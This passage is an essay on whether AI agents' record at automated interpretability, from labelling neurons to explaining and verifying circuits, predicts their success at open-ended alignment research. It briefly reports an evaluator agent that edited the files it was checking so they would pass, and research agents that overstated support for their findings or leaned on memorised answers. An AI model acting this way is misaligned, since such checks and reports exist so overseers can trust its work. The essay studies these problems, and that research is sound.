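# Does success at automated interpretability predict success at open-ended alignment research?

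## What the question asks

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. Interpretability, which many alignment researchers consider a branch of their field, is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over the past few years, researchers have begun to hand parts of this study to AI systems, from writing a one-line label for a single neuron to carrying out a whole investigation. This is called automated interpretability.

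Many people in the field hope to hand over much more to AI. One reason, which Jan Leike gave in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) when he co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, is that a laboratory can add AI researchers far faster than human ones, because it only has to buy more of the chips that run them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) add in *TASTE* that human safety researchers may not keep up with the risks if AI systems come to do much of AI development.

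These plans assign the work to research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps with little human help. Such systems can already do parts of interpretability, so their record there might help predict how well they will do in the rest of alignment research. The rest includes a lot of open-ended work, where nobody gives the researcher a fixed target and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to test and what a result means. Whether the record in interpretability is representative depends partly on what interpretability work involves.

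### What interpretability researchers study

Developers design a training process that adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside a neural network, rather than writing the network's abilities by hand. In almost all cases, they cannot explain the abilities that result. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it more precisely.

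The simplest part of a language model to look at is the neuron, which computes one number, its activation, for each piece of input. An attention head is a larger part that carries information from one word of a text to another. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, not to one each as researchers once hoped, and attention heads can also do several unrelated things. Much of the field therefore looks for features, which are patterns of activation, usually spread over many neurons, that track a single property of the input, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. One small network, for instance, learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. People do not add this way, and researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned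 it.

Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of reverse engineering as three steps. Researchers split the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the way they split the network. AI can help with any of these steps. In a modest use, a language model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a label for it. A more ambitious agent proposes which components form a circuit, then switches some of them off to see whether the behaviour goes away. Inventing a new way to split networks up is more ambitious still, and choosing a research programme, which means deciding which networks and questions deserve years of attention, goes even further. Their January 2025 review still listed automating these steps among the field's open problems.

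### Right answers, scores and proxies

These jobs differ in how people can judge the agent's work. Some have a ground truth, a known right answer to check the output against. For example, if a researcher secretly trains a model to flatter doctors and then asks an agent what is odd about the model, the ground truth is that it flatters doctors.

A scored task is one whose output a fixed procedure can grade without an expert judging each case. Ground truth makes scoring easy but is not required. For example, there is no official description of a given neuron, but a program can still rank proposed descriptions by how well they predict the neuron's activations on fresh text. The definition of understanding in the review by Sharkey and colleagues supports this kind of scoring, since a claim about a mechanism implies predictions and a computer can easily test many of them.

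A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the property of interest, as a benchmark of truthful answers stands in for honesty. Alignment research relies on proxies much more than research on making models more capable does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers can improve a model's coding by repeatedly training it and measuring the code it writes, but they cannot find out whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers instead test how models behave in staged situations, look for warning signs in their internals, or try techniques on weaker and safer models. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred from the results about the powerful model.

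The same number can be both a score and a proxy. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes an automated audit that Leike, who now works at Anthropic, calls the company's best alignment measure, though a very imperfect one. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate language model then judges the transcript. The procedure produces numbers that Anthropic has used to guide its training. An agent that improved those numbers would have succeeded at a scored task. Whether it had made the model safer would depend on how closely the audit results track behaviour outside the audit, which the numbers alone cannot show.

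### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Researchers often classify research tasks as crisp or fuzzy, a distinction that Leike drew in a 2024 essay and that Bowkis and colleagues adopt. A crisp task, such as writing the code that runs an honesty test on a model, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The two are ends of a spectrum, and most real research tasks fall between them.

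Judging which of two safety research proposals is better is a fuzzy task, and the TASTE benchmark measures how often experienced researchers agree on it. Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written proposals on a five-point scale, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above chance. After it, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Some of the initial disagreement had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, and some was about whether a technique would work at all.

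The labels let a program grade a model's choices on an otherwise fuzzy task. However, the ground truth is human agreement. The filtering removes proposals that researchers disagree about, which may well include the ones where good judgement matters most. If the researchers who agree share a mistake, models will score higher for making it too.

The hardest class is fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise. On these tasks human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval does not show that an answer is correct. Many other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could write down exact rules for what counts as a bus in a photograph, for example, but almost anyone can tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a hard-to-supervise task from alignment. Researchers experiment on a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately trained to have some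 fault. They must then decide how relevant the result is to whether a more capable successor is secretly pursuing its own ends. Experts can disagree about this, or agree and be wrong. Training an agent on their approval would teach it to produce conclusions they approve of. Bowkis and colleagues start from this problem in their larger argument that automated research could yield convincing but mistaken safety assessments.

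The labels fit single tasks better than whole jobs. An agent that automates red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) can report a crisp success rate, but it also makes less crisp judgments about which faults to look for, what situation to build, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up. Similarly, in a circuit study, the test of one component may be crisp while the claim about what the circuit is for may not be.

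### What "predict" can mean

The claim that success at automated interpretability predicts success elsewhere could be about ability, checking or timing. It could mean that agents good at interpretability will be good at other alignment work, that the methods people use to verify interpretability results will also work on other results, or that automation elsewhere will follow soon after.

The prediction about ability can hold, because the agent's skill carries over, while the prediction about checking fails. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent with a year of excellent interpretability results to write threat models, or accounts of how and under what conditions a system could cause harm, for a new model that will run the laboratory's own computers. The agent writes forty. Thirty are very good, better than the staff would have managed, but ten rest on a subtle mistake about what the new model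 would be able to see. The staff read all forty and find them equally persuasive. In the circuit work, a sceptical colleague could switch off a component and watch the output change, but no comparable test exists for a harm that has not happened yet.

The laboratory's next step is a separate matter. A cautious laboratory might keep people on threat modelling for another decade, while a hurried one might adopt all forty accounts the same week because of the agent's interpretability record. Automation would then have arrived quickly in a field where nobody can check the work. Methods of checking can also carry over to alignment research when the agent's ability does not. A proof checker will verify a formal proof about alignment as readily as any other proof, but this is of little use if the agent cannot find one.

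The claim about ability is hard to test on tasks where nobody can check the work. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about training, noting that researchers cannot directly measure whether a skill has generalised to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. Researchers then have to build a substitute such as TASTE, where the early results do not suggest that skill carries over easily. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the human labels on 60% of pairs, compared with the researchers' estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks. I would put limited weight on these results because the uncertainty on each model's score is about ten percentage points either way, and general agentic skill differs from skill at interpretability.

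How soon a task can be automated depends on why it is hard to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post, argues against treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and one commenter there expects tasks that are only expensive to verify to be automated much sooner than the others. That seems broadly right, because a laboratory can pay for an expensive experiment, and can hope that the price falls, but it can't pay for a check that nobody has thought of.

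### Two views of the evidence

On one view, interpretability is a representative early case of automated alignment research. Nobody tells the researcher in advance how a network performs a computation. She has to form a hypothesis, design an experiment that could disprove it, and interpret messy results. Other empirical alignment research requires much the same skills, so on this view an agent that learns them has learned something general. Leike's optimism draws on Anthropic's alignment work more broadly, but it also supports the idea that automation could extend gradually to more of the field. By his account, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code by January 2026, could run standard workflows mostly on its own, did most of the transcript reading, and had passed the team's brainstorming interview. He grants that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task and that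 his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025. But he says researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas and could write and refine scoring rubrics in others. Where agents' research taste still falls short, he suggests they could try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the interesting ones. These are one company's reports about its own model, and the proposals for compensating for poor taste have no results to support them yet.

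The other view holds that the parts of interpretability AI has taken over so far are atypical, because they are well posed and can be scored. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the general argument that deep learning has been able to optimise almost anything people could measure, so a task that is easy to verify is also one on which a model can be trained. If so, early automation mostly shows which tasks could be scored. Another LessWrong post, *benchmarking real work*, adds that benchmarks favour the same gradable tasks and so tend to overstate what models can do, though its evidence that models do worse under manual grading is anecdotal. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* states the view most directly, even though it is optimistic about interpretability and expects AI to take over even the open-ended part of that field, probably between 2027 and 2030. That forecast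 relies on checking progress automatically. Research on power-seeking or corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction from its developers) has to turn a vague concept into a precise one, and no one can write down the metric before doing that work. The post therefore does not assume the same timetable for those problems, though it leaves open that other areas of alignment may suit automation.

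## Explaining single neurons, where a score exists

The idea that interpretability could be an early sample of automated alignment research goes back to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a plan published before ChatGPT. The plan had three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. The third pillar depended on the claim that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". Human researchers would review more and more of the AI systems' work, and eventually hand over almost all of the thinking. Interpretability had little place in this plan, and OpenAI listed it among the areas where it was underinvesting.

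By May 2023 automated interpretability had become the showpiece of OpenAI's alignment plan. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and grade a short explanation, or label, for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI presented the study as part of the plan's third pillar: "we want to automate the alignment research work itself". It also predicted that explanations would improve as models did.

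Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a four-year effort to work out how to align systems much smarter than people, by first building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It also proposed a second use for automated interpretability, which was to search such a system for "problematic internals" to help confirm that it was aligned. A demonstration can succeed with rough labels that improve over time, but someone who relies on labels to clear a model for use needs them to be right.

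### Explain, predict, score

The procedure has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages of text alongside the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a label, such as "movies, characters, and entertainment" (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most. Second, GPT-4 receives only the label and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Third, a program computes the score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron give about 0.

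Suppose a neuron responds to the weekend, and GPT-4 labels it "days of the week, especially at the weekend". These are invented activations for five words, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday | 10 | 9 |
| Sunday | 8 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 7 |
| carpet | 0 | 0 |
| river | 1 | 0 |

The real activations average 4 and the predictions average 5. The program subtracts each column's average from its entries, multiplies the two differences for each word, and adds the products: 24 + 16 − 6 + 20 + 15 = 69. It then divides by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. Both sums are 86, so the score is 69/86, or 0.80. The label "Saturday and Sunday", with predictions of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, would score 0.98. OpenAI improved real labels in a similar way, by using GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples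 and then to revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

The slightly wrong label in the example, with its score of 0.80, would have been among the best in OpenAI's study. Of 307,200 neurons, OpenAI found over 1,000 with labels that scored at least 0.8, and said most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The "vast majority" of labels scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

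OpenAI's experiments only partly supported its expectation of steady improvement. More capable explainers wrote better labels, though the gains were slow and GPT-4 still did worse than people. But scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. A laboratory that wants to inspect its largest model therefore faces two opposing trends.

### Functions with known answers

A low score is ambiguous, because the label may be bad or the neuron may have no short description. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 functions built for the test, so the right answer for each is known. Some functions do arithmetic and some rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by returning a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The agent being tested cannot see inside a function, so it chooses inputs,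 looks at the outputs, and then writes a description.

One function returned a high number for words related to road transport. A GPT-4 agent first tried cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house, and only "car" scored high. It then tried other vehicles, found that buses and motorcycles scored high while boats and helicopters did not, and concluded that the function responded to "ground transportation vehicles". This was close, but "train" had scored only 0.13, so the agent should have narrowed its answer to road transport.

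Schwettmann and colleagues graded the descriptions in two ways. When the agent wrote code, they ran it and compared its outputs with the function's. When the agent wrote a sentence, another model read it and picked which of three examples came from the function. On the same family of letter-rearranging functions, the GPT-4 agent succeeded 23% of the time by the code test and 82% by the sentence test, which vague descriptions can pass more easily.

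The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed small exceptions, such as a region where a function behaved differently. It also tended to begin with common words, which rarely reveal a function that responds to a narrow concept such as arachnids. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them relevant, its success on functions that detect a concept rose from 56% to 89%. These results are from 2023 models, and current agents may well get far more right.

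FIND is closer to research than labelling from a fixed set of passages, because the agent designs its own tests. But every function has an answer that a person wrote down in advance, each experiment takes moments, and the agent only has to describe what the function does, not how. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024), Schwettmann hoped that FIND would help interpretability the way clean benchmarks had helped language models. That may be right, but it is also a reason to expect the parts of the field that can be graded to advance first.

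### Cheaper scores, and how far to trust them

Researchers have since moved much of this work from neurons to features. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Predicting an activation for every token is expensive when there are millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five cheaper scores. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that using detection and open-source models cuts the cost by a factor of about 150.

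These scores are based on using a label as a rule for sorting text. EleutherAI, the research group behind several of them, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers "stop" in other contexts, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

Some newer methods also test what a feature does to the model's output. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), researchers amplify a feature and, separately, two random ones, and a judge model uses the label to identify which effect came from the labeled feature. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o instead reads the passages that most activate a feature and scores the feature with a rubric. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human annotators, but the procedure doesn't test any predictions against the network. The score measures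 whether a judge finds the feature coherent, so it is closer to approval than to ground truth.

Even the scores that do test predictions can be unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the wording and the model that wrote the labels. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder, which is often what researchers want to compare. For the original prediction score on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. For three of the four scores tested, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. The average scores barely changed, so looking only at averages would miss the problem.

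Chen found a different weakness in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. In most of the passages that activated a feature, the most active word was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked reached 98% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases. The language models that read the labels reached 84%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and under a less favourable assumption the rule reached 88%.

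This does not show that the models used the shortcut, and Chen's test did not show that the shortcut had changed the ranking of features. The labels also contain real information. On new passages without the central cue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. But a reader can't tell from a high fuzzing score alone how much of it is due to the label.

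### What a good score leaves out

The clearest test of whether high-scoring labels are correct came a few months after OpenAI's study. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing things each label described, and searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and half of what activated them did not fit. Within this top group, labels with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate.

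OpenAI's score can miss an error in a label because it was based on ten passages per neuron, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", and the random five will almost certainly not contain "2001", so the label gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about 2001.

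Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's behaviour. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with their activations when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so some neurons did affect the answer, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. They found no single neuron whose replacement changed the answer in the expected way.

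Bills and colleagues also had a causal score, which replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in the model's output. It took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. The two findings are compatible, because a good imitation of a neuron's activity can preserve the output without showing that the neuron carries the concept in its label. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word or might count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

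Neurons may also be the wrong units to label. Bills and colleagues searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favors directions because the search adjusted them to raise this score, but it still suggests that the choice of unit mattered a lot. A person had to propose directions before the score could be used to compare them with neurons. Atkinson and Feucht conclude that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers do not know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take.

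OpenAI wrote that there was "a long way to go before these techniques can surface behaviors like dishonesty". It also warned that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation and not a mechanism. This seriously limits the use of such labels in auditing a model, since harmful behaviour may appear only in unusual situations.

### What success with labels predicts

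Neuron labels give the most support to the prediction about checking, but only for claims that a program can test against the network itself. These include many other claims about what happens inside networks, but not threat models.

The record also gives only mixed support to OpenAI's premise that evaluating research is easier than producing it. GPT-4 could generate hundreds of thousands of labels, but a different team, Huang and colleagues, had to design a better test to find out how often the best ones were wrong. Much of that test ran automatically once it was designed, which suggests that the hard part of checking was knowing what to measure.

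The evidence about ability is weaker. Writing a label from 20 passages is more like captioning than running a research project, and FIND adds only short experiments on small puzzles. An agent that fails at these tasks will probably struggle with harder ones, but success does not show that it could choose a good question or interpret an ambiguous result.

This evidence gives little support to the prediction about timing. OpenAI published labels for every neuron in a model within two months of GPT-4's release, yet Sharkey and colleagues still listed automating interpretability research as an open problem in January 2025. Labelling came early because a language model could already do it roughly and because there was a way to score the labels.

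## Explaining circuits, where the score runs out

A neuron's label can be used to predict the neuron's activation on each word, so a program can check the label against the network. An explanation of a circuit is harder to check because it describes each component's role in a computation, such as copying a name to the end of a sentence, and two researchers can describe the same role quite differently without either being wrong. Programs can already find many of the components that matter for a task, but people still do most of the work of figuring out what each one does. Researchers have begun to try AI agents on that work.

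The best-known circuit is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small. It handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the published explanation, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the end.

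### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained, including this one. The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of components, and studied one component at a time. It could look up which words a head attends to and which next words a component's output favours. It could also use activation patching, the kind of replacement test that Huang and colleagues had run on neurons. After each batch of results, the agent wrote several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Once it had described every component, Claude grouped the components by role.

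For one of the name movers, the agent made up sentences to test whether the head works with verbs other than giving, and with companies instead of people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name, which is close to the published role. It added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

GPT-5 graded the agent by matching each of its explanations to the closest human explanation for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues describe the results as competitive, though the agent usually did not match the human explanations perfectly. Over repeated runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. A much simpler baseline did about as well. It used a fixed procedure to run the same kinds of experiments, and Claude then wrote the explanation in a single pass. So letting the agent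 choose its own experiments, as a researcher would, brought no consistent gain.

### Problems with the answer key

This could mean that the agent's experiments were of little use, or that the grading failed to capture their value. Haklay and colleagues found several problems with the grading, starting with the human explanations. An earlier paper had described head 2.6 (head 6 in layer 2, counting from zero) of the small model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 examples from a large text collection, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

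The old label may still be right, since it described the head's role in one task and the check used general text. But the grading counts any answer that differs from the label as the agent's mistake, even though the agent's answer may have been more accurate.

A similar problem affects a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original paper labelled 40 of the circuit's heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and reported that only 12 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention more than half the time. One head did so in 2% of cases.

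The grading also doesn't account for how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's follow-up tests as a key advantage over the baseline. A tested conclusion does deserve more trust than a lucky guess, but their comparison doesn't show that the tests improved the explanations.

The biggest problem for predicting how agents will do on new research is that the answers may have been in the model's training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles, including all three name movers. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during its analysis it never said that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and still got some components wrong. On the circuit for objects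 in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it often guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example sentence.

To find out whether Claude was using its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result at random, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to the wrong words, and gave the agent a mixture:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

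The agent sees the real results when α is 0 and only shuffled ones when α is 1. Accuracy on the indirect object circuit barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had just been reciting the paper, the noise should have made little difference at any level.

The lack of change at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name, and α is 0.6. The right name then keeps at least 0.32 in every sentence. The shuffled copy adds a false peak of 0.48, but this tends to land on a different word each time. Someone who compared ten sentences could still find the real pattern, and someone who already knew what to look for would find it more easily. So the test rules out pure recall, but it can't show how well Claude would have done if it had never seen the paper.

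### Scoring by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that does not need human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately, measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, and average the two changes over 40 examples to get the distance between the heads.

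They then score a whole grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette. For each head, *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with the distances reversed gets −0.5. The grouping's score is the average silhouette over all heads.

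| Circuit | Random grouping | Expert grouping | Agent, average | One-pass baseline, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The expert groupings scored higher than the random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the score measures something real. The agent's groupings usually score between the two, but on objects in boxes, the largest circuit, they are closer to the random groupings than to the expert ones. Results vary a lot between runs, and the agent's best run on acronyms scored 0.30, well above the experts. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to pick the best of several runs, though a run picked this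 way will tend to look better than it is. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, but in Pythia-160M there was essentially no relationship.

The score only measures how an agent groups the heads. If an agent puts the name movers in one group but wrongly describes them as detecting verbs, its score stays the same. The description, which is the part a person would read, still needs a judge. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

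### Circuits built to order

Another way to avoid both recall and doubtful answer keys is to use networks built to contain a known circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, and wrote down what each of the networks' 163 components does. One network outputs, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components detects each "x", and another averages the detections.

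Khan and colleagues' agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent revises it, for up to three rounds. It then assigns the component one of five roles, describes it in a sentence, and describes what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at assigning roles, with 79% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the whole task, with 83%. The models did worse on the one-sentence descriptions of components, where none scored above 0.59 out of 1.

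The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because by the benchmark's counts, someone who called every attention head an "aggregator" and every other component a "mapper" would get 64% without looking at the networks. An agent can also describe the whole task without much interpretability, because it sees example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, at 77%, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without ever loading the network.

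The commercial models rarely proposed hypotheses that went beyond their observations, but they had more trouble with testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% of Claude's. One weak plan was to test the hypothesis that a head averages the "x" detections from earlier positions by disabling the head and seeing whether the output changed. This could show that the head matters, but not that it computes an average.

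Still, testing helped. Without it, Gemini's accuracy in describing the tasks fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%, though GPT-5.4's fell by only three points. This is better evidence that an agent's experiments help than Haklay and colleagues found, perhaps because these agents could not rely on published answers.

Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but it may be harder to get agreement on what counts as a good test. Khan and colleagues had two people rate the outputs and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.96 on whether the description of a task was correct, but only 0.46 and 0.37, on two sets of outputs, on whether a planned experiment properly tested its hypothesis. So what counts as a good experiment is fairly unclear even in a tiny network whose workings people already know.

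Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a natural circuit, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They ran their own experiments to establish a reference role for each component. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and one of Gemini's. Yet Gemini had written the best descriptions on the artificial networks, narrowly ahead of Claude. On Llama, it often mistook signals that accompany the right answer for causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the result suggests that success on circuits with known answers may not carry over to natural ones, even within interpretability.

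### Rerunning an agent's work

In these experiments, the agent starts with a circuit that someone else has found. In a complete study, the agent also has to find the circuit and write a report, often for readers who will never run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs the code. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an agent tried to replicate a known result, ten in which an agent investigated an open question (such as how a model represents sarcasm), and ten written by people.

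The evaluator, itself an agent based on Claude Code, uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the reported numbers, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on coherence, which covers whether the plan, code and conclusions are consistent with each other.

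These figures do not show that agents are much worse than people, because one failed item was enough to count against a project. On average, the human projects passed 79% of items and the agents' projects passed about 75%. The human projects did much better on statistics, where six of the ten adequately reported the uncertainty in their main results and none of the agents' 20 projects did.

Some of the individual failures are more worrying. An agent replicating the indirect object circuit reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It had run the circuit without the rest of the model, which should have preserved most of the model's preference for the right name. The circuit preserved −4.2% of that preference, meaning its output slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent may have relied on its memory of the published work, which is what Haklay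 and colleagues were worried about. In another project, an agent claimed that a circuit was important even though disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and another 51 that they had missed. In one of these, an agent had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 on the full dataset. When Bai and colleagues did not let the evaluator run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%.

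The 20 failures that only people caught tended to involve interpretation. In one, an agent presented a number as a finding about several tasks when it came from translation alone. There are also reasons to be cautious about the agreement figures. The experts were three of the study's own authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, and it generally tended to avoid negative verdicts.

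### A "dream problem" for research agents

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of this evaluator, Tan (2025) called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, researchers can test many of the findings by intervening on the model, and good software already exists. *MechEvalAgent*, a post about the same project, adds that the field's methods follow regular patterns.

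All of this makes experiments easier to run, but it helps less with deciding what the results mean. Tan said in the same talk that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. In one of his examples, an agent was supposed to validate a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on the list it had been given. An automated evaluator can catch this kind of error, but Tan acknowledged that his group did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

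Work on circuits weakens the sceptics' argument that scoring makes interpretability unlike other alignment research. Someone who explains a circuit has to decide what an attention head is for, which experiment would settle the question, and how strongly to word the conclusion. Experts disagree about these decisions, as they do in other alignment research.

However, agents' success on the fuzzy part of interpretability is much less well established than their success at labelling neurons, so the optimists still lack the evidence they need. Haklay and colleagues found that agents' explanations agreed well with published ones, but some of the published explanations were doubtful and the model had memorised at least one of them. Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by using artificial networks, and the agents' descriptions of components there were mediocre. An optimist could reasonably reply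 that these are early agents, and that even the human explanations do not hold up perfectly.

The prediction about checking has more support, since other empirical alignment research also produces code that an evaluator can rerun. Rerunning the code would catch an agent that misreports its experiments, but it would help less with one that runs the wrong experiment and reports it honestly.

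## A proposal to automate the invention of interpretability methods

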